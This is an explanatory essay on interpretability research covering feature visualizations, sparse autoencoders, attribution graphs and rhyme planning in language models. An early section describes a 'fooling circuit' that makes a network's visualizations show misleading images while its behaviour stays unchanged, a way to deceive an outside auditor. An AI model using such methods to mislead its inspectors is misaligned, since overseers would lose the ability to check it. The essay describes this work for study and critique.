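Both studies tested ordinary networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything without changing how it classifies photographs.

Their first method relies on the fact that feature visualizations look very different from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished image. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier, *E*, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then combined it with a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to donuts:

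- *B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)
- *C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)
- *A* = *B* + *C*

Here *k* is a number larger than any activation of *D* or *F*, say 100. If the input is a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is max(0, *D* − 100), which is 0, and *C* equals *F*. The new unit *A* therefore responds to feathers. If the input is a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so *B* equals *D* and *C* is 0. A feature visualization of *A* will therefore show a donut, although *A* does not respond to donuts in photographs.

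Geirhos and colleagues added this "fooling circuit" to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1. They could shuffle all the visualizations among the units, or make units display the *Mona Lisa*. The classifier's occasional mistakes lowered the network's accuracy on a standard test only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no classifier. It added units that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that synthetic images cause. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualization and left that network's accuracy unchanged.

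A reader can't detect shuffled visualizations from image quality, because a donut in place of a feather looks as clear and convincing as the original. The *Mona Lisa* would make anyone suspicious. Undetectable manipulation matters most if a company has a reason to hide something from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues thought such cases might rarely be plausible and treated the circuit mainly as a proof of concept. They also cite other work showing that an attacker can change which photographs activate a unit most, so photographs are not a complete defense either.

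### Different paths through an ordinary network

The fooling circuit sends synthetic images and photographs along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether an unmodified network does something similar. They made feature visualizations for ten classes in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit represents a known class, such as a type of animal. They then compared the activations these visualizations caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

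Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between feature visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. A visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an airplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture with the wrong colors can still show a cat. But the difference continued into layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described as responding to parts of objects.

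Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network's output units, because most of the images in the 2017 article showed channels in earlier layers. The result does make it risky to assume that a recognizable visualization produces high activation in the same way as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues still considered the method useful for exploration, though not for confirming a hypothesis, and recommended combining it with other methods, including photographs. The 2017 article had similarly described it as one tool among several.

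Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualizations can guarantee. A feature visualization approximates the input that activates a unit most, and we can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10. Someone who always guesses 5 is never wrong by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no method of guessing from only the most and least activating images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues found. People can do well on the units of a particular trained network, but they can't tell from the pictures alone whether a new unit's pictures will mislead them.

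### More recognizable pictures since 2025

Researchers still use feature visualization. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 version to directions in a network's activity that stand for concepts such as "boat" and "horse", and *SALVE* (2025) applies similar techniques to sparse autoencoder features. But the images are often repetitive and hard to read on newer networks.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) produced clearer images by adjusting each one until its activations in several layers had about the same distribution as those from real photographs, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. To test the images, the researchers used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class each image was meant to show. For ResNet-50, CLIP was right for 6.7% of images made with the 2017 approach, 66.6% of VITAL's and 69.1% of real photographs.

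VITAL's images are more recognizable, and Görgün and colleagues say that some resemble paintings by Manet. But when the unit stands for a class, the method copies its statistics from photographs of that class, so an image may look like a dog partly because the researchers supplied photographs of dogs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL did better than other synthetic methods when participants rated how well images matched a word or a set of photographs, and when they described the images themselves. The study did not compare VITAL with simply showing people the photographs, so it doesn't show whether synthetic images now work as well as photographs do.

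Using photographs as the baseline also has problems. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in a network's early layers often respond to only a few small patches, sometimes a single one, so a whole photograph reveals little about them. The paper shows the patches instead. Searching a large collection for the right photographs also takes more computation than generating an image, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some researchers now use both kinds of image. Colin and colleagues gave their participants a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature appeared in each photograph.

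### Did attractive images mislead readers?

The synthetic images helped people predict a network's activations, but less than photographs did in the first task and about as much in the second. None of the experiments compared readers' trust in an attractive article with their trust in a plain one, so they do not show that the images' beauty misled anyone.

The nearest evidence, from Borowski and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Their participants gave the synthetic images neutral ratings and were more confident with photographs, which were also more useful. However, they saw the images in a laboratory, without the elegant page and explanatory captions that Distill readers had. Those readers might have found the same images more convincing.

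Colin and colleagues found a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Participants were most confident when describing features from a network called DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet when other people had to point to where a feature appeared in a new image, DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six networks, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, while a comparable network scored 86. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they don't. But the differences in confidence were small, and Colin and colleagues did not vary how attractive the images were, so there is no reason to attribute the mismatch to the images' appearance.

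Zimmermann and colleagues said their result contradicted a widespread intuition among researchers, so many in the field had probably expected too much of synthetic images. The pictures may have raised these expectations, but so may the argument that generated images isolate causes, which sounds convincing even in plain text. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some readers the argument with the pictures and others the argument alone.

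## Sparse autoencoders in 2023: one finding published in two formats

In autumn 2023, two groups reported within three weeks of each other that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in language models. Their publications happen to allow a rough comparison between a plain article and a polished one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is a conventional paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Anthropic, is an interactive article on the Transformer Circuits site.

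### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as few features are active at once.

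A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. Let *x* be the list of a layer's activations on one token (a word or part of a word). An encoder turns *x* into a list of feature activations *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, which is usually longer than *x* but consists mostly of zeros. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the loss

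‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and *α* sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 4. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with a penalty of 7*α*, or a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5*α*. Both reconstruct *x* perfectly, so the loss is lower with the single feature. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If *α* is 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.5, not 5. This shrinkage is one reason many later designs limit the number of active features directly.

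The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. An autoencoder can score well with features that no person would recognize or that the model does not use, so both groups had to look for other evidence that their features were real.

### The two studies compared

| | Conventional paper | Interactive article |
|---|---|---|
| First posted | September 15, 2023 | October 4, 2023 |
| Authors | Five, from groups including EleutherAI and Apollo Research | More than 20, all at Anthropic |
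| Models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | A one-layer model with 512 neurons, trained for the study |
| Activation samples per autoencoder | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Baselines and controls | Individual dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical methods | Individual neurons and a model with shuffled weights |
| Ratings by people | None reported | One author, blinded |
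| Outside checks | Peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference | Invited comments, including a replication |
| Format | 20-page PDF with 18 figures | Long web page with a feature browser |

Both groups drew on a December 2022 forum report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and each thanked members of the other for feedback. Sharkey also co-wrote the conventional paper.

Cunningham and colleagues relied on automated scoring. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other passages, five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In early layers, the features scored far higher than every baseline. In the next-to-last layer, they did about as well as the best baseline, independent component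 analysis, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the baselines.

The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behavior. Given a sentence about Alice and Bob in which Alice gives a snack to someone, a model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They replaced some feature activations with those from a sentence about Alice and Vanessa, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second sentence. They needed fewer edits to get equally close with these features than with principal component analysis, a common way of splitting data into directions.

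Bricken and colleagues closely examined four features, which responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer files as text). For each, they checked which text activated it, how it affected the model's predictions, whether any single neuron matched it, and whether a similar feature appeared in a second model. The Arabic feature passed every check. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature.

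To see how interpretable the other features were, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored features and neurons in a blinded test with a maximum score of 14. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn could not even guess what a typical neuron represented. A rater's leniency can't easily explain a gap this large, but Jermyn was the only rater and had worked on the project. The gap was smaller in an automated test. Claude used descriptions of features to identify which tokens they made more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

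The article therefore had better figures than the paper and offered more evidence on most points, but the paper had better baselines. Bricken and colleagues compared their features only with neurons, so their readers could not tell whether a sparse autoencoder did better than an older statistical method.

Both groups reported the limits of their methods. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The autoencoder had therefore lost a lot of information. In the main example in Bricken and colleagues' article, the reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. They also wrote that they had no good systematic way to tell whether they were extracting high-quality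 features, and were to some extent "wandering in the dark".

### Anthropic's feature browser

The browser, which Brian Chen built with support from Distill's co-founder Shan Carter, has an entry for every feature from 90 autoencoders. Each entry shows passages with the active tokens highlighted, along with the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Colored underlines mark the predictions that got better or worse when the researchers switched the feature off.

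Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the four features in their detailed study because those were easy to analyze. The browser let readers view all 4,096 features of the main autoencoder in random order, and the team encouraged them to do so and repeat the rating experiment.

Readers can learn much more from a few examples when the features are sorted randomly. If authors choose 20 clear features out of 4,096, the reader knows only that at least about 0.5% of the features are clear. If a reader draws 20 at random and all are clear, the true share is probably high, because even if 86% of the features were clear, the chance of drawing 20 clear ones would be only about 5%.

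The browser also showed examples from across each feature's activation range. Bricken and colleagues thought their own earlier research had relied too much on the strongest examples, which can make a neuron with several meanings look as if it has one. For the Arabic feature, 98% of tokens were in Arabic script when its activation was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active. A page showing only the strongest examples would have made the feature seem to respond almost exclusively to Arabic script.

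A separate view showed every feature active on each token of 25 passages. Confusing features were harder to overlook in this view because they appeared next to clear ones. But Anthropic chose the passages, and readers of either view still saw stored results.

Bricken and colleagues also left 460 of the 4,096 features out of the ratings: 168 that never activated on 100 million examples and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million. They reported this openly, but their "typical" feature was therefore typical only of the remaining 89%. They found almost none of the very rare features interpretable.

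Cunningham and colleagues used a safeguard that took much less work and no designer. They printed the first five features in their autoencoder's arbitrary order, with descriptions and scores. The highest score was 0.57, for a feature that responded to the number 5 and some names. Another feature, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was worse than useless for predicting activations. Five features are a tiny sample, but the table gave readers a fair idea of how uneven the results were.

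The two formats also made different kinds of checking easy. Anyone with a web browser could inspect Anthropic's features in a few minutes. The conventional paper was unusually easy to rerun for readers with programming skills, because the code and models were public and training one autoencoder took under an hour on a single graphics processor. Anthropic trained its model on a public text dataset to help others reproduce the work, but repeating it at full scale meant processing 8 billion activation samples.

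### Who received the credit

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper 19 days before the article appeared, and researchers still credited both in 2026. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) called the two studies pioneering. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) credited both with establishing useful features in language models, but cited only the conventional paper when they first defined the method.

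Total citations would be a poor way to compare the paper and the article. The conference record lists Huben as the paper's first author, while the preprint lists Cunningham, so researchers cite it under both names. Many also cite both the paper and the article, which adds one to each total even if only one of them influenced the research.

Anthropic seems to have had more influence on later research. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) wrote that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for mechanistic interpretability researchers. They gave the example of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which they said "inspired a flurry of followup work", and listed 11 follow-ups. They did not mention the conventional paper there, although they cited both papers when introducing the method.

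Saphra and Wiegreffe did not trace where the follow-ups got their ideas, so some may owe as much to the conventional paper. The two groups also overlapped in later work. One of the 11, Anthropic's own larger study from 2024, lists an H. Cunningham as an author, presumably the same researcher.

The forum report came first, the conventional paper nine months later, and the article last. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, this order mattered little, because the article got the credit for starting the wave. Bricken and colleagues, however, credited Sharkey's team for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options.

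### The earlier language research that newcomers missed

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analyzing language models for years before 2023. They held a workshop on the subject in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular at NLP conferences. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a second community then formed around mechanistic interpretability, a term that Olah coined in Distill's Circuits thread. Its members often came from outside NLP and worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their research on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it.

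The newcomers also missed a lot of earlier work. Reading lists in popular guides to the field often began with work from 2021 or 2022, and several NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe listed seven papers on sparse encoding in language research from 2018 to 2023. In one, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) had already used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable patterns in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The 2023 studies still added something important by looking inside working language models and testing how the features affected predictions.

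Anthropic's attractive pages don't explain this neglect well. Bricken and colleagues cited Subramanian's paper in a long discussion of earlier research, while Cunningham and colleagues did not cite it at all. Their conventionally formatted paper looked much like any NLP paper, yet mechanistic interpretability researchers noticed it. Its authors already belonged to that community, which probably mattered more than the layout.

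Saphra and Wiegreffe also emphasized money and opportunities. Charities had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and NLP researchers increasingly adopted the label. They did not attribute Anthropic's influence to its design. Both had published in the older community, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social-media posts, so other participants might describe it differently.

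### Random models and random features

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model. He found that the core results seemed to replicate and that many of the features were interpretable, and Anthropic published a summary of his results with the article. Later researchers asked whether interpretable features show that an autoencoder has discovered something the model learned.

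Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well a model, prompted separately with the description, could recognize the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

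A random network still responds consistently to each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "file" even though the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and they could not make sense of most of the others. They published these features too and invited readers to check. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions in a trained model but did not report a test on a model with random weights.

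Heap and colleagues confirmed that automated scores were relatively low for random versions of small models, but found that the gap between trained and random models narrowed in larger ones. However, features in the later layers of trained models depended less on particular tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The average scores didn't reflect this difference, which the Anthropic team had noticed by reading examples. Heap and colleagues concluded that high average scores don't prove that sparse autoencoders find learned features, but did not conclude that they fail to find them.

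Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

One of the restricted versions was called random, but training could still turn each feature's direction by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the tests are too easy than that the trained features are meaningless.

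Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs reconstructed this data fairly well, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. A reader could therefore browse thousands of sensible-looking entries from an autoencoder that had missed most of the features in the data.

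### Results on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful by trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks.

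A detector based on a single autoencoder feature was much worse than the probe and could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice misleading formatting differences in its data.

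Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They did not consider the method useless. They noted that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. One task can't settle the question, but they also cited negative results from other groups on other tasks.

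*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's result in 2023, co-wrote both this study and DeepMind's. In a post titled *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they had wanted the method to win, and that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them until they built stronger baselines.

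These results are compatible with many of the 2023 observations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend separating four claims: that an autoencoder recovers the true features, that descriptions of the features are accurate, that the model uses the features, and that they help with a practical task. They count a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts activations on new text. On average, the descriptions in both 2023 studies had at least moderate support. Neither study showed that its features were the true ones or that they would outperform simpler tools on practical tasks.

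### How much of the difference was polish?

The conventional paper passed peer review, and researchers still cited it alongside Anthropic's article three years later. Its authors got credit from specialists without an interactive page. But this is only one successful paper, and its authors were well connected, so it is weak evidence of how specialists would receive an equally plain paper by an unknown researcher with no contacts at Anthropic.

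Anthropic's greater influence has too many possible causes to attribute to polish. Anthropic is a leading AI developer, and it announced the work on its main website the day after publication. Its team used at least 160 times as many activation samples per autoencoder and examined individual features in more depth. The team also presented scaling the method to the largest models as the next step, which leading companies were well placed to take. Researchers may have taken up the method because they expected Anthropic to keep investing in it.

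Comparing other articles on the Transformer Circuits site doesn't separate these causes either, because they also carry Anthropic's name and have much the same style. A plain paper from Anthropic that attracted as much follow-up research would be evidence against a large effect of polish. An equally influential interactive article from an unknown group would show that a famous name isn't necessary, although people might have been attracted by the research itself.

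There is also little sign that polish caused the excess enthusiasm Smith and colleagues described. The later problems affected a claim both groups had made, and the researchers who felt tricked were looking at their own experiments. Anthropic's browser may still have added to the enthusiasm, since hundreds of clear examples can make a method feel more reliable than it is. Random sorting prevents an author from selecting what readers see, but readers can still wrongly assume that a clear feature must be one the model learned. The shuffled-model features addressed that assumption directly and would have been almost as informative in a plain list.

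## Attribution graphs and the Transformer Circuits page format

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which even an accurate list of features doesn't do. It published two long interactive articles about them in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, mostly using a small 18-layer research model. Its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

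Presentation is harder to separate from evidence with attribution graphs than in the earlier cases, because the researchers needed good design to do the research as well as to publish it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs' raw data was not particularly useful on its own, and they called their interactive interface one of their most important contributions.

### From a model to a graph

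A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The neurons in MLP layers are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for these layers called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces its own input.

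"Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the layer where it reads the model's activity and to every later layer. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and *W*₁₃ converts them into contributions to layer 3. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

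Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For the small research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original was right on them but less than 80% confident.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the outputs match because of the error nodes. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the output.

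Once attention is fixed, the influence of one feature on another equals the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions from all sources add up to the "say Austin" feature's total input. In the graph, each feature active on a token is a node, and each contribution is an edge.

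### From millions of edges to one diagram

In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the small model completes a made-up acronym, continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

The first step in simplifying the graph is pruning, which removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. A node's total influence is the sum of its influence along every path to the output. For example, if a "say DAG" feature supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and a "Digital" feature supplies half of the input to "say DAG", then the influence of "Digital" along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

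Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for another acronym, each pruned to a different degree. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned parts.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
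| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default works well for readers because it cuts the graph from 236 nodes to 55 while lowering completeness by only 0.17. But it leaves 30% of that input unexplained, and 55 nodes are still too many for a simple figure.

The researchers next group similar nodes by hand into "supernodes". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one box, which removes any differences between them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a way to reduce this manual work.

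Ameisen and colleagues also labeled the features by hand, replacing a complicated pattern of activity with a few words. Addition problems gave them a rare chance to check these labels, because they could run every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expected labels to be worse in less tidy areas, such as refusals of harmful requests.

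In the finished diagram, three paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter in the right position, to "say DAG" and the output. "National" has little influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

Diagrams like this often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that register that a prompt is about math, so Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the diagrams account for. Readers can therefore look up a completeness score for a graph with 55 nodes, but not for the diagram of a few boxes that most of them will remember.

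The interactive graphs let readers see the detail behind the diagrams, but the graphs are edited too. For the Haiku article, Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs an extra time, after tagging nodes of interest to keep them in. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token. Both changes, which an appendix describes, make the graphs easier to explore. But a reader who opens a graph to check a diagram sees one that the researchers pruned with that diagram's main parts in mind.

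### Testing a diagram on the original model

A graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers test its predictions by changing features in the original model. For the acronym, they reversed the activations of one supernode at a time. As the diagram predicted, reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". In each case they chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, so the results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its typical size.

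Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their technique holds features at the changed values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph. They rely most on changes in what the model writes.

Their clearest test of this kind used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin. The team had also settled its labels and groups before measuring the results. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route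 is only part of the explanation.

In broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. Changes to the copy and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict the effects of a change better in nearby layers than in distant ones.

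### How visible the limits are

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called their examples success cases and a biased sample, and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This plainly worded warning appears in the introduction, before the first case study.

The published failures are polished too. In one, Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that it chose "B" because certain features were active on the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". In another, a user asks for malware in garbled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the garbled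 words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused.

The authors disclose the limits, but less visibly than they present the figures. The one-in-four statistic appears once, before a series of case studies in which the method works, and someone who follows a link straight to a single case study may never see it. The simplified diagrams also don't indicate how much they leave out, and this would be hard to add because the researchers didn't measure it.

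*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* opens by saying that people often treat the output of these tools as a reliable description of the model, when it is an approximation. The abstract offers no survey to support this. If it is right, the warnings in the articles have not reached everyone who uses the method.

### When a cleaner graph skips a step

The choice of transcoder also affects how tidy a graph looks. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these features, which makes the graph much easier to read.

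The merged cross-layer graph may also be wrong about the mechanism. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that the merged graph cannot show this back-and-forth, so it is unfaithful if the original model works that way. Anthropic later published a note with a toy example in which a transcoder diverges from the mechanism it imitates.

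*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied the problem in a small network whose workings were known. The network first checks whether two inputs differ and whether another two differ, then combines the answers. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the result directly from the inputs, leaving out the intermediate step. Training rewards accurate output and few active features, so it can favor a shortcut that needs fewer features.

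This danger differs from that of attractive typography because the simplification happens before anyone designs a page, so a plain PDF of the same graph would be just as misleading. But researchers who value clean graphs have a reason to prefer the method that produces them, and Ameisen and colleagues listed simpler circuits among its main advantages.

### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

The best check on the method is to apply it where researchers already know much of the answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with GPT-2 Small, an older public model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out in 2023 much of how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

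Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but that the overall picture was "somewhat less clean". Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so they could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the answer only if the starting year was 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task, and another promoted small numbers.

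Goodfire built its graph from a single prompt and suggested that combining several prompts might remove some of the irrelevant features. It also chose particularly clear or interesting features to show, so the full set may be even messier.

Goodfire used Anthropic's public software to draw the graph but skipped the manual grouping. If it had put most of these features in a box labeled "larger years", the diagram would probably have looked much like the known mechanism, and readers would not have seen how differently the features behave. This is a good reason to publish at least one ungrouped graph with every finished diagram.

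In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review of the method. By then, several groups had rebuilt it and reproduced many of the original findings on small models. For example, Gemma-2 2B also activated Texas features as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. But the review warned that each graph traces a single prompt, not a general algorithm, and that there were often too many error nodes to follow the important paths. Transcoders can also "shatter" orderly structure inside a model. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs showed a collection of lookup tables.

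### The rhyming rabbit in other models

Outside researchers have paid particular attention to the Haiku article's case study on poetry. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. A striking plot shows what happened when they suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at different points in the prompt. Only a change at the line break affected the last word. They concluded that Haiku plans its rhymes, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

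Other models gave mixed results:

- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same prompt to Gemma-2 2B, which ended its line with "habit" but showed no evidence of planning.
- *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active for words rhyming with "night" and also on the line break after the first line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond specially to the line break.
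- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest could plan one word ahead, choosing "an" because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the Haiku article, so this was not a fully independent check.

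*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two easily confused claims. The first is that researchers can read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at some position, and the second is that replacing this activity changes the rhyme. Only the second implies that the model uses the information, and Anthropic's plot was persuasive because it seemed to show the model doing so.

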